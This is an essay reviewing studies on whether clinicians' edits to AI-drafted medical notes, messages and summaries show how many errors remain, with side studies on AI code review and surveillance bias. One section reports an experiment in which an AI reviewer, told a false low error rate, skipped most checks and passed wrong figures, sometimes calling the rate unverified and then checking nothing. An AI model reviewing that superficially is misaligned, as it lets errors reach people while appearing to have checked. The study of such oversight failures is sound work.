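Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area read 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply, and edited the replies before "sending" them. Four drafts contained errors. One misspelt a drug name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

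For each of these four drafts, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians sent a reply that still contained the error. Only five caught the ketoacidosis. According to Medical Economics, 35% to 45% of physicians, or seven to nine people, sent each erroneous draft unedited. The others who missed the error must have edited the draft and left the error in. That is between four (13 minus 9) and eight (15 minus 7) physicians per draft.

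| What happened to each erroneous draft | Physicians out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Sent without any edit | 7 to 9 |
| Edited, with the error left in | 4 to 8 |
| Edited, with the error corrected | 5 to 7 |

Between 11 and 13 physicians edited each erroneous draft, a rate of 55% to 65%, but only 25% to 35% of physicians detected the error. Somewhere between 36% and 62% of the edited replies were therefore left uncorrected.

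This is direct evidence that a reviewer can read a draft closely enough to change it and still miss a serious error, which the arithmetic of edit rates only allows for. A physician might soften the opening of the reply about the stomach bug, add a line inviting the mother to call back, and send it. Those changes would make the physician look engaged in the edit log, even though the reply still missed that the child needed to go to a hospital.

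PcMED Project reports that the 20 physicians missed, on average, about two-thirds of the four erroneous drafts, leaving about two errors behind for each one they corrected. Only one physician corrected all four. Yet 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, 75% that they were safe to use and 70% that they were accurate, so asking these physicians what they thought of the drafts would not have revealed the problem either.

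Biro and colleagues suspect that vigilance dropped because most of the drafts were sound. That is plausible, but the experiment can't separate this from other causes, because all the physicians received AI drafts and no comparison group wrote replies without them. A physician who hasn't kept up with vaccination guidance would give the same outdated advice without a draft, and some physicians might have mistaken the ketoacidosis for a stomach bug even without a draft suggesting it. The detection rate of one-third reflects all of these misses, whatever their cause.

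The study also included only four errors and 20 people, too few to compare types of error. The patients were fictitious, so no physician could remember a child from an earlier appointment. Judging how informative an edit was would also require the edit rate for the 14 sound drafts. If physicians changed about 60% of those too, knowing whether a reply had been edited would not help identify wrong drafts.

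### Frequent edits without measurable improvement

Heavy editing is no more reliable as a sign of quality. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested g-AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients by text chat. It is designed to give no diagnosis or advice during the interview. Afterwards it drafts a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and a message to the patient. An experienced primary care physician then reads the transcript and the drafts, edits the drafts, and decides whether to send the message.

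Actors played the patients in 60 scenarios with known answers. Twenty physicians reviewed the drafts, and 19 others rated the notes before and after editing, which nobody had done for the hospital summaries. For comparison, early-career physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants interviewed the same actors under the same rules and wrote their own notes and messages. The reviewing physicians didn't know whose work they were reading.

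The reviewers judged that about 40% of sections, across drafts by the AI system (g-AMIE) and by humans, had a clinically significant reason for an edit. For the plan section of g-AMIE's notes, the figure was 50%. Yet the independent raters found no statistically significant improvement in the diagnoses or management plans after editing. For g-AMIE, the edits improved diagnostic quality in only four of the 60 scenarios and reduced it in 13. The raters also thought that the reviewer had not edited the patient message appropriately in 43.3% of cases.

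The raters scored g-AMIE's unedited notes above those of both human groups for readability, completeness and accuracy. A manager who saw only the edits would probably conclude that g-AMIE's drafts were poor and that the physicians had repaired them, but the ratings support neither conclusion.

Edits may have failed to improve the drafts partly because there was little room for improvement. After review, an AI grader found the right diagnosis at the top of g-AMIE's list in 81.7% of scenarios. Since the edits lowered diagnostic quality more often than they raised it, most of the drafts probably had the right diagnosis before review. The human groups scored lower, at 53.3% for the physicians and 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Edits to their notes improved diagnostic quality more often, in 12 and 10 scenarios respectively. Vedadi and colleagues point out that this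 pattern could also be regression towards the mean, in which unusually good or bad results tend to be closer to average when measured again.

The ratings also may not have reflected some real improvements. Vedadi and colleagues read through the edits and found that the reviewers consistently corrected confabulations. Removing an invented symptom makes a note more accurate, but it might not change a rater's opinion of the diagnosis. Other edits served purposes that a rater might not share. Some reviewers shortened g-AMIE's long notes by deleting the reasons for its diagnosis, which a rater might reasonably have wanted to keep, and some edited with billing or the next clinician in mind.

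So the result shows that experienced physicians can make many edits they consider clinically important without a second group of physicians seeing a better document. It doesn't show that the edits corrected nothing. The reviewers had no training in the task and couldn't question the patient, and Vedadi and colleagues think that training and familiarity would improve the combined performance. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study and has an obvious interest in a finding that doctors can't easily improve on its system's drafts.

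The 13 scenarios in which editing made the diagnosis worse also expose a gap in the simple equation for retained errors, which counts only the errors that were in the draft. If reviewers introduce an error into a share $i$ of all documents that would otherwise have been correct, the share of final documents with an error is

$$q(1 - d) + i$$

Edits that introduce errors also raise the edit rate. A high rate could therefore mean many corrections, many changes made for taste, or some new errors. In most experiments, researchers don't check for new errors separately.

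### Light editing of drafts that were mostly good

A document can be good even if it received few edits. In *Editing with AI*, nine ophthalmologists at an Indian eye hospital answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one doctor wrote an answer from scratch, another edited a draft from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and a third typed instructions for GPT-4o to revise its draft. Other doctors in the group then rated the answers without knowing how each was produced.

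The doctors who could edit the drafts directly changed only 34 of the 144, or 23.6%. Their answers scored higher than those written from scratch on accuracy, completeness and safety. The raters marked seven of them as harmful, compared with 14 of the answers written from scratch. In this experiment, a hospital would have been right to take the low edit rate as a good sign.

The timing data are also some evidence against careless review. Doctors spent an average of 50 seconds on each draft they edited and 28 seconds per draft overall, which implies about 21 seconds on each draft they left unedited. The unedited drafts were around 60 words long, so that was enough time to read them once at an ordinary pace. But the times varied widely, and the average could include many quick clicks and a few long pauses.

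But an unedited answer didn't always mean that the doctor agreed with it. One doctor said he had edited only where he strongly disagreed. A draft told patients they could wash their hair after one week. He would have said two, but he left it because it was "not completely wrong". If two weeks is the right advice, he noticed an error that never appeared in the edit log. Doctors who tolerated more discrepancies like this would lower a hospital's edit rate further without any improvement in the drafts.

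The answers doctors wrote from scratch averaged 90 characters, while the edited drafts averaged 335. Some of the advantage of the AI drafts, especially on completeness, may therefore come from how little busy doctors type. The raters also compared ways of producing an answer, rather than each draft before and after editing, so their scores don't show whether the 34 edits improved anything.

Hazra, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, studied how people edit abstracts of scientific papers. After excluding three people whose responses were malformed, they had 297 participants with a background in computer science, who each edited three abstracts, for a total of 891. Some participants started from the published abstracts and others from versions that GPT-4o had written from extracts of the same papers. The researchers told half of each group where their abstracts came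 from. Three reviewers with graduate training then compared each edited abstract with the published original, and the editor could earn a $15 bonus if at least two reviewers accepted the edited version.

Editors who didn't know the source changed about 63 fewer characters in the AI abstracts than in the published ones. Reviewers accepted 70.6% of the edited AI abstracts and 73.0% of the edited published ones, a difference that was not significant. In the hospital summaries, too, people edited the AI text less and reached about the same overall verdict.

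On average, editors changed the AI abstracts less than the human ones, but editors with doctorates changed the AI abstracts more. Hazra and colleagues think that experienced writers may be better at spotting the oddities of AI prose. If so, a department could raise its edit rate by giving the same drafts to more senior staff.

Hazra and colleagues also report that more editing predicted a higher chance of acceptance, which seems to contradict the idea that few edits are a good sign, but a comparison within the study weakens this finding. Editors who knew that their abstract came from an AI system changed 210 characters on average, and reviewers accepted 77.3% of their abstracts. Editors who didn't know changed 245 characters, and reviewers accepted 70.6%. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the group that edited less had the higher acceptance rate, so the amount of editing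 can't explain why it did better. Perhaps those editors chose their changes more carefully.

The scoring rule may also have rewarded editing for its own sake. Reviewers scored each abstract from 0 to 100, where 50 meant that it was as good as the published original, and only scores above 50 counted as acceptance. If an editor found nothing wrong with a published abstract and left it alone, an honest reviewer comparing the two identical texts would give it 50, and it would be rejected. An unedited AI abstract faced no such automatic rejection, because it already differed from the original.

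Reviewers in this study accepted an abstract if they thought it did justice to the research, and they did not have to check its statements against the full paper. An edited abstract could therefore get all three votes with a wrong number in it. The study gives some evidence about how editing relates to reviewers' approval, but very little about the errors that remain after editing.

### An AI reviewer with the wrong error rate

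In all these experiments with people, the quality of the drafts is hard to separate from the care of the reviewers. Lijo's checking model predicts that a reviewer who trusts drafts too much will work faster and miss more errors. He tested this prediction on an AI reviewer instead, which let him keep the drafts the same and change only what the reviewer believed about them.

Each draft was a short financial brief with figures such as revenue and net income for three companies, and it contained at most one wrong figure. The reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, had a tool that showed one line of one company's accounts per lookup, and nine lookups were enough to check the whole brief. Under its instructions, each lookup took 3 minutes and each missed error lost 10 hours. A full check therefore took 27 minutes and was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong (27 minutes divided by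 600).

Lijo used 40 drafts, 12 of which contained a wrong figure, for a true error rate of 30%. The reviewer went through all 40 with the correct error rate in its instructions, and again in separate sessions with a stated rate of 3%.

| 40 drafts, 12 with a wrong figure | Stated rate 30% (true) | Stated rate 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of lookups | about 9 | about 2 |
| Reviews with no lookup | 0 | 29 |
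| Wrong figures corrected | 12 | 3 |
| Wrong figures passed | 0 | 9 |

With the false rate, the reviewer made about seven fewer lookups per brief and passed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. The corrective edit rate fell from 30% to 7.5%. The drafts were the same both times, but someone who saw only the edits would have thought the second batch was four times as good as the first.

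The errors got through because the reviewer didn't look up the lines that would have exposed them. Whenever it did look up such a line, it corrected the figure. A warning didn't help much. In a third set of 40 reviews, the instructions gave the 3% figure but said to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. The reviewer still passed a wrong figure in 17.5% of briefs, and in 26 of the 40 reviews it described the 3% as unverified and then checked nothing.

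This experiment is not evidence about people, as Lijo acknowledges. The reviewer was given its costs in writing and mostly calculated whether a full check was worthwhile. The stated rate of 3% was below the 4.5% (27/600) at which it would be, so skipping the check was a sensible response to false information. A tired doctor doesn't decide how long to read a note by making that calculation. The experiment also used only one model, and a single author designed and ran it. He fixed the design and hypotheses before the main run but didn't register them externally.

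The experiment has some direct relevance where organisations use one AI system to check another's drafts, because the people who configure the checker may tell it how reliable the drafts are. If that estimate is out of date or too optimistic, the checker may let more errors through while making fewer corrections, which would look like an improvement.

### From the laboratory to routine work

One counterexample is enough to refute the claim that fewer edits always mean fewer retained errors, and the hospital summaries provide one. The patient messages refute the claim that an edited draft is a corrected draft. Both results hold against these claims even if the laboratory differs from a clinic, because the claims allow no exceptions. Experiments are also the best way to learn what causes a change in edits. At a hospital, the drafts, the workload and the doctors' trust may all change in the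 same month, whereas an experimenter can change one and hold the other two fixed.

The percentages are much harder to apply to other settings. Suppose a clinic has a corrective edit rate of 4% and borrows the detection rate of one-third from the patient-message simulation. It would conclude that 8% of its replies still contain an error. The true figure would be 1.7% if its physicians catch 70% of the erroneous drafts, and 16% if they catch 20%. The estimate depends almost entirely on the borrowed detection rate, and there are reasons to think that rate could be too high or too low.

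Physicians in routine work may do better than in the simulation because they know more. The residents in New York were editing summaries of patients from their charts, after 10 minutes of reading. The physicians in the messaging simulation had never met their fictitious patients, and g-AMIE's reviewers had only a transcript. A doctor who edits a note of her own visit an hour later remembers what the patient said. She also has more reason to care, since a real patient may come to harm and she will have signed the note. (A doctor who signs a discharge summary for a colleague's patient is closer to the residents' position, and the laboratory figures may be a better guide to her.)

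Physicians may also do worse in practice than in the messaging simulation. People who know that researchers will examine their work probably read more carefully than usual. Errors were common in the simulation, appearing in four of 18 drafts (22%). Lijo mentions the low-prevalence effect, a well-known finding that people doing visual searches miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. If only 2% of a clinic's drafts contain a serious error, its physicians might catch a smaller share of those errors than they would at 22%.

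The experiments were also short. Each physician in the messaging simulation reviewed 18 drafts, and each ophthalmologist handled 32 across the two conditions that used drafts. None of these studies followed the same reviewers for months as they got used to a system that was usually right. If attention fades over thousands of drafts, studies this short would miss most of the decline.

The edit rates in these experiments also don't transfer well to everyday work. The residents were told to improve every text and the abstract editors could win a bonus, so both groups had an incentive to make changes that busy professionals don't have. A clinic whose doctors edit less than these volunteers might have better drafts, less time, or no one asking for improvements. To find out which, it would need to measure errors in its own documents, with its own reviewers working at their usual pace.

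## What edit data from deployed systems show

A hospital can collect edit data from the first day it uses a drafting tool, but it gets error data only if someone checks the drafts for errors. The University of California, Davis, collected both in its pilot of an AI scribe, which 31 volunteer physicians used to draft 7,545 clinic notes in July and August 2024. Taylor and colleagues asked each physician to assess 20 of the drafts, and the vendor reported how many words the physicians changed.

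The physicians assessed 356 drafts (4.7%), usually on the day of the visit. They looked for omissions, hallucinations, bias and *accidental inclusions*, which are things someone said in the visit that the draft got wrong or attributed to the wrong person. They also rated, from 0 to 5, how much harm each error could do if nobody corrected it.

| Error in the draft | Drafts out of 356 | Drafts with a rating of 4 or 5 |
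|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Hallucination | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Accidental inclusion | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |
| At least one of these | 114 (32.0%) | 19 (5.3%) |

Omissions were the most common error, but hallucinations were about twice as likely to be potentially serious. If the assessed drafts were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 contained a potentially serious error before review.

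Technical problems limited the note-level edit data to 960 notes. Physicians left 14.9% of these unedited and changed 9.0% of the words in the median note. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. They all used the same scribe in the same two months, and quality scores were similar across specialties, so differences in draft quality are unlikely to explain much of that range. The physicians' habits and what their specialties expect of a note probably matter more. If so, a clinic's average could drop simply because its heaviest editor went on leave.

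Other deployments show similar extremes. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* reports that four of the 207 clinicians accepted their drafts with almost no change.

### Heavy editing of highly rated notes

The pilot's results for four specialties don't fit the idea that physicians edited mainly to correct errors. If they had, the specialties with the best drafts should have edited least.

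| Specialty | Drafts rated | Median score (out of 4) | Lowest score | Notes with edit data | Median share of words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family practice | 182 | 4.00 | 1.80 | 571 | 8.3% |
| Internal medicine | 115 | 4.00 | 1.40 | 364 | 9.5% |
| Otolaryngology | 26 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 21 | 34.4% |
| Paediatrics | 18 | 3.80 | 3.00 | 4 | 22.4% |

The ear, nose and throat specialists gave full marks to every draft they rated, yet changed about a third of the words in their median note. Internal medicine physicians changed less than a tenth, although some of their drafts received low scores.

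The otolaryngology figures come from only 26 rated drafts and 21 notes with edit data. Three otolaryngologists took part, so one heavy editor could have produced the high median. The paediatric edit figure comes from four notes, which is too few to be reliable.

Still, a physician might rewrite a draft that contains no errors. The survey covered only errors relevant to patient safety, so a draft could get the top score and still be badly organised for a surgeon. Clinicians told Guo and colleagues that they rewrite text to match the norms of their specialty and put more effort into notes that billing staff or lawyers scrutinise closely. The otolaryngologists may also have corrected small errors without reporting them, and the published figures fit either explanation.

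The kind of change can also be ambiguous. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, doctors edited 248 drafts and added about eight words for every one they deleted. The median draft had 168 words, and the doctor added 50 and deleted none. Some additions may have repaired omissions. Others may have been ungrounded edits that recorded something nobody said aloud, such as what the doctor felt when she pressed on the patient's abdomen.

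Jeong and colleagues used GPT-4o to group the changes made to each draft into *atomic edits*, each containing all the changes made for one reason, and to label them with tags such as "factual error" or "omission". Such labels could show whether the otolaryngologists at Davis were correcting mistakes or rearranging sentences. They would not help with the 14.9% of notes that physicians left unedited.

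### Edits and errors from unconnected samples

The Davis pilot measured errors in one sample of notes and edits in another. The published results don't link the two, so they don't show what, if anything, physicians changed in the 19 drafts with a potentially serious error.

If both samples represent the whole pilot, physicians left 149 of every 1,000 drafts unedited, and 53 of every 1,000 contained a potentially serious error. All 53 could be among the unedited drafts, with their errors now in patients' records, or all could be among the 851 edited drafts and have been corrected. If the errors were spread evenly, about eight would be in unedited drafts and the other 45 in edited drafts, where physicians may have changed something other than the error. The share of signed notes with a potentially serious error could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 5.3%, even if the physicians' assessments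 were perfect and they introduced no new errors.

Matching edits to errors note by note would narrow this range, but someone would also have to check whether each edit fixed the error. In the patient-message simulation, physicians often edited a reply but left a dangerous error in it.

The assessments are also a poor guide to normal review. Physicians filling in the survey had just been asked to look for omissions and hallucinations, so they probably read those drafts more carefully than usual. They may well have corrected every error they reported, but we can infer little from that about the other 95% of drafts, which physicians reviewed without a survey.

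A physician's assessment also misses any errors she didn't notice, so the 5.3% may be too low. It could be too high if physicians exaggerated the danger of some errors, since the severity ratings were subjective and each draft had one rater. Taylor and colleagues suggest that future work could have several people compare the drafts with visit transcripts.

*For the record*, a review, reports that human checking of notes produced by speech recognition cut clinically significant errors by about 88%, from 63.6% to 7.8%. Comparing errors before and after checking directly measures how much the reviewers improved the notes. The result may not apply to AI drafts, because a misheard word in a dictated note often makes the sentence absurd, whereas a sentence that a language model invented usually reads well.

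### The case for monitoring edits

Despite these problems, Taylor and colleagues recommend tracking edits as a sign of both note quality and physicians' vigilance, and they have good practical reasons for doing so.

Edit data require no extra work from physicians. A vendor's software can calculate edits for every note, although technical faults meant that the pilot got note-level figures for only 13% of its notes. The survey took a median of 38 seconds to fill in, yet the physicians, who were volunteers and received regular reminders, completed only 57% of the assessments requested. A hospital that asked all its doctors to do this indefinitely would probably get a much lower completion rate.

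Edit data also accumulate quickly. If notes and assessments were spread evenly over the two months, the pilot would have produced about 850 notes a week but only 40 assessments, about two of which would report a potentially serious error. If serious errors doubled, a hospital might see four such reports the next week instead of two, which could easily be chance. If the share of unedited notes rose from 15% to 25%, complete edit data would make the change obvious within a week.

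The speed of edit counts is most useful for detecting sudden changes. Suppose the vendor updates its model overnight and physicians in every clinic change twice as many words the next day. They probably didn't all become more careful on the same morning, so the update is the likely cause, and the hospital can compare drafts from before and after it. This works even if nobody knows what level of editing is normal.

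If edits rose after a model update, the hospital would still need to read the drafts to learn whether they had become less accurate. The new model might write longer notes, which physicians shorten, or use headings they dislike. An update could also make drafts read better while leaving more out. Edits would then fall, and the hospital might mistake the drop for an improvement in accuracy.

Gradual changes are harder to interpret. If a physician's share of unedited notes rises from 10% to 60% over six months while her colleagues' shares stay the same, she may have stopped reading carefully. Or she may have learned to state her findings aloud during the examination, so that the scribe captures them and her drafts are better. If a manager told her to edit more, she might just change more of the wording without correcting more errors.

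The edit rate may also stay steady as drafts get worse if physicians catch a smaller share of the errors.

Taylor and colleagues are investigating how well the vendor's metrics correlate with physicians' ratings. This would show whether physicians edit the drafts they consider flawed, which the otolaryngology figures put in doubt, but not whether they notice the flaws, because the same physician edits and rates each draft. Suppose 20 of 100 drafts contain an error and the physician notices five of the errors. If she edits those five drafts and rates them as flawed, then leaves the other 95 unedited and gives them full marks, her edits and ratings will correlate perfectly even though 15 documents are still wrong.

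### Harm reports from the physicians who used the drafts

A Stanford pilot in 2025 relied more heavily on physicians' reports. Every night, its tool, MedAgentBrief, used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to draft a summary of each patient's stay from the doctors' notes. Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* reports that 11 physicians on a 24-bed unit received the drafts by email each morning and could use or ignore them. Over ten weeks, they used AI text for 219 of 384 discharges (57%).

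The physicians gave feedback on 100 summaries and reported omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in two. They judged that, without edits, 88 had no potential for harm, 11 had some potential for mild harm, and one was likely to cause moderate harm.

This is decent evidence that the drafts contained few obvious dangers. The physicians were responsible for the patients, so they had good reason to object to a dangerous summary. They also made many criticisms, so they were clearly reading the drafts they commented on.

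Physicians gave feedback on 100 summaries, which included 88 of the 219 they used (40%) and 12 of the 165 they didn't (7%). A physician who sees that a summary is useless may just delete the email, in which case the worst summaries would be the least likely to get feedback. She may also have ignored a good summary because she had already written her own. Even if the 100 were a random sample and the physicians noticed every problem, finding no severe harm among them would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

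The reports also can't include errors that the physicians failed to notice. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* quotes the published study's conclusion that the omissions were "identifiable during physician review". But physicians had to identify an omission to report it, so the feedback doesn't show how many others they missed.

April Liang, a physician in the study and one of its authors, told Stanford that the summaries were especially helpful for complex patients with long stays whom she met shortly before discharge. One draft highlighted a patient's anaemia, which the family doctor needed to know about and of which Liang hadn't been fully aware. If the draft had left the anaemia out, she might not have noticed, and in that case her feedback form would have reported no omission. The drafts may therefore be most useful for the patients whose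 physicians are least able to check them.

Physicians reported hallucinations in 11.5% of drafts at Davis and 2% at Stanford. Stanford's tool was newer, cross-checked its drafts against the notes and added citations, so it may have produced fewer hallucinations. But the Davis physicians were checking drafts about conversations they had taken part in, which made hallucinations easier to notice and may also explain part of the difference.

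The one summary that a physician rated as likely to cause moderate harm reported a switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics. It omitted that the patient had already completed a nine-day course and was taking the oral antibiotics to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. Two independent investigators decided that the summary posed no risk. They would have had to examine the other summaries in the same way to find dangers that no physician had reported.

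Neither pilot measured errors in the signed documents, but Small and colleagues had raters compare edited texts and found more confabulations in the AI versions that had needed less editing.

### Merge rates when review becomes thinner

Software companies keep better records of review. A programmer submits a code change as a *pull request*, which colleagues can comment on, approve or reject before the company merges it into the product. The *merge rate*, the share of pull requests the company accepts, is roughly comparable to a hospital's rate of signing drafts. The review system also stores each reviewer's comments and approvals, so researchers can see some of the checking as well as its result.

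*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached the target in the tenth month. By then it had labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. The total number of pull requests had risen to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them had risen to only 1.5 times.

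| Share of pull requests | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 91% | 85% |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | about 19% | about 84% |

He and colleagues describe the merge rate as "essentially flat", although the share of pull requests that the company didn't merge rose from 9% to 15%. Review changed much more, with the share of pull requests that no person reviewed rising from 11% to 32%. Because the total number of pull requests also tripled, the number that no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold. A typical reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

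He and colleagues remark that "the merge rate says little about quality" once review becomes lenient or automated, because the check before merging has changed. A merge in 2024 usually meant that a person had looked at the code, but by April 2026 it often meant that only an AI system had. The same caution applies to a hospital's signatures if doctors begin to sign more quickly.

Less human review doesn't prove that the code got worse. He et al. looked at *reverts*, in which programmers undo an earlier change, and found that their share of pull requests fell slightly. Programmers also weren't more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next one or two weeks. The AI reviewers may have caught much of what people no longer looked for. He et al. treat these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that the measures miss defects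 nobody has fixed yet and code that will be hard to maintain. Reverts also require someone to notice a problem, so they share some of the weakness of edits.

When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, the AI-authored ones were no less likely to get a human review. They also received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first human review to merge. Review became thinner across the whole company as the volume grew. These comparisons are correlational and come from a single company with an unusually strong commitment to AI.

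### Counts that rise when people look harder

Hospitals had trouble with counts that depend on attention long before AI drafts. Many studies have found that voluntary reports greatly underestimate how often medication errors happen. Staff don't report errors because they are short of time, fear punishment or see no benefit in reporting. Other methods, such as watching nurses give out drugs, can find errors that nobody would have reported. A ward with few incident reports may therefore be safe, or its staff may rarely report anything.

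Blood clots after surgery are a more surprising example because a clot is physical and a scan can confirm it. Hospitals try to prevent clots with drugs and compression devices, and public quality reports have compared hospitals by their clot rates. Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues (2013) tested whether these rates also depended on how often hospitals looked for clots, in *Evaluation of surveillance bias and the validity of the venous thromboembolism quality measure*. They used insurance claims for 954,926 surgical patients at 2,786 American hospitals and divided the hospitals into four groups by how many scans they did.

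| Per 1,000 surgical patients | Hospitals that scanned least | Hospitals that scanned most |
|---|---|---|
| Scans for clots | 32 | 167 |
| Recorded clots, adjusted for risk | 5.0 | 13.5 |

Hospitals that scanned about five times as often recorded 2.7 times as many clots. Those with more accreditations and other signs of quality gave preventive treatment slightly more reliably (95.5% of the time against 93.3%) but had higher clot rates (6.4 per 1,000 against 4.8). A patient who chose a hospital for its low clot rate might have picked one that rarely scanned for clots. Bilimoria and colleagues call this *surveillance bias*. Sicker patients could explain part of the pattern, since they need more scans and get more clots, and risk adjustment based on insurance claims can't remove all such differences. But *Postoperative Venous Thromboembolism Outcomes Measure* (Chung, Ju and colleagues, 2015)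 cites several studies that found the same bias.

Edit counts can mislead by making the AI system look worse in a department whose doctors read drafts closely than in one whose doctors skim them.

The bias may be weaker for the most serious cases. *Risk of Clinically Relevant Venous Thromboembolism in Critically Ill Patients With COVID-19*, a 2021 meta-analysis of 16 studies, found more lung clots overall in studies that scanned a larger share of patients, but no clear relationship once it excluded clots confined to the smallest branches of the lung's arteries. One possible reason is that a large clot tends to make the patient visibly ill, which prompts a scan even at a hospital that does few.

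There is little reason to expect serious errors in drafts to be as conspicuous, so a hospital can't assume that its edit counts reflect those errors when its doctors read quickly. One extra zero makes a tenfold overdose, and the rest of the sentence reads the same as it would with the right dose. Most physicians in the patient-message simulation missed even the child's diabetic ketoacidosis.

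## Choosing the standard that decides what counts as an error

Counting the errors left in signed documents requires comparing the documents with a reference standard. There are at least five such standards, and they can give very different counts for the same documents.

| Standard | What it can detect | What it misses | Does it depend on the reviewer under test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer's signed text | Errors that the reviewer corrected | Every error that the reviewer overlooked or tolerated | Completely |
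| A text written without seeing the draft | Content that the draft lacks or handles differently | Errors that both texts share, and the difference between a mistake and a choice | No, if someone else writes it |
| The source record (audio, transcript or chart) | Invented, altered and missing facts | Anything nobody said or wrote down, and the doctor's own mistakes | Slightly, if the reviewer wrote part of the chart |
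| An expert panel | Unsafe advice, and omissions that matter | Errors that the experts overlook or disagree about | No, if the reviewer isn't on it |
| An AI judge | Many added or altered facts, in every document | Most omissions | No, unless it treats the signed text as correct |

### Why the signed text can't be the standard

Suppose a hospital compares each draft with the note the doctor signed and counts every clinical difference as an error in the draft. An invented symptom then counts as an error only if the doctor deletes it. If she overlooks it, the two texts match and the draft counts as accurate. If she signed every draft unread, the hospital would count no errors.

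Using the signed text as the standard is circular, because the hospital assumes that the review caught every error and then uses the result to judge the drafts. Leaving stylistic edits aside, the hospital measures the corrective edit rate $e = q \times d$, where $q$ is the draft error rate and $d$ is the share of errors that reviewers correct, but it reports this rate as $q$. Teams A and B, whose true draft error rates were 5% and 40%, would both report 4%. Both would also report no errors remaining after review, because the signed text would be compared with itself.

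The same method can make drafts look worse than they are. Jeong and colleagues estimate that more than 45% of 30,000 notes from a deployed scribe contained at least one ungrounded edit. Their AI tagger flagged 57% of the notes, and a researcher confirmed 80% of a sample of 20. With so few checked by hand, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to a half. Anywhere in that range, a hospital that counted every clinical difference as an error would often blame drafts for lacking information that their source material didn't contain.

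Jeong and colleagues want to use edits as a quality signal by training models to write what the edited versions contain. They tested this on hospital summaries with simulated edits, because real edits aren't public. After training on all the edits, three small models wrote summaries more like those that clinicians write, but also added statements that the patients' notes didn't support. One model's average accuracy score fell from 3.39 to 1.94 out of 5. When the researchers undid the unsupported edits before training, the models kept much of the improvement with little or no loss of accuracy.

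They also tried to separate global edits, which most clinicians would make, from personal ones. The tagger, which uses OpenAI's GPT-5.5, labels each edit using the draft, the edited version and the patient's earlier notes. Nurse practitioners then labelled 25 of the edits, with three judging each one. The tagger matched their majority view in only 13 cases, about what guessing between two labels would achieve. The nurse practitioners were unanimous in just 16, so part of the problem is that experts don't agree on which edits are personal. A hospital that tried to exclude personal edits from its edit rate would face the same difficulty.

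These filters can only undo edits, so if a clinician leaves a wrong dose in a note, it stays in the training target and the model learns it as correct. The experiment couldn't measure how much harm this does, because the simulated clinician compared the draft with a finished summary and was told to make the clinical content match. A model trained on real reviewers' edits might keep making the errors they tend to miss.

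### Comparing the draft with an independent reply

A clinician who writes a reply without seeing the AI draft can't be influenced by it. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives the example of a 32-year-old woman on an acid reflux drug who was worried about constant nausea. The AI reply suggested that the medication might require some adjustment in diet. The physician asked whether she could be pregnant. A busy reviewer might have found the diet advice reasonable and sent it, but comparing the two replies shows that the AI left out the question about pregnancy.

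The article reports on the study by Seegmiller and colleagues, which drew on 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians at a rural American health system. It says the portal uses AI to draft replies, but according to the paper, the health system doesn't use these models for live messages, and the researchers generated the drafts themselves. They set aside about 144,000 conversations for training and tested the models on 700 messages, 100 of them partly synthetic. For 300 of the 700 messages, they compared the drafts with replies clinicians had actually sent, and for the other 400, with replies clinicians wrote for the study.

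How much a draft differs from a physician's own reply doesn't measure error. Seegmiller and colleagues had three clinicians answer the same 40 messages and treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another. These drafts scored 0.24 on average, where 1 means the content matched completely. The best AI system, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with extra instructions, scored 0.26 on messages of the same kind. Treating difference as error would make the clinicians about as wrong as the AI system.

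Suppose a patient feels dizzy after starting blood pressure tablets. One doctor asks for her home readings, another lowers the dose, and a third books an appointment. All three replies might be good care, even though they have almost no content in common. The clinicians in the study disagreed especially about whether to tell patients what to do if their symptoms got worse, and some thought such advice was more of a burden than a benefit.

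The comparison is still useful for estimating how much work a draft would save, which is what Seegmiller and colleagues set out to measure. It can also draw attention to a missing question, like the one about pregnancy. But someone has to decide whether the draft or the reply was better, and a draft that matches the reply exactly may contain the same mistakes.

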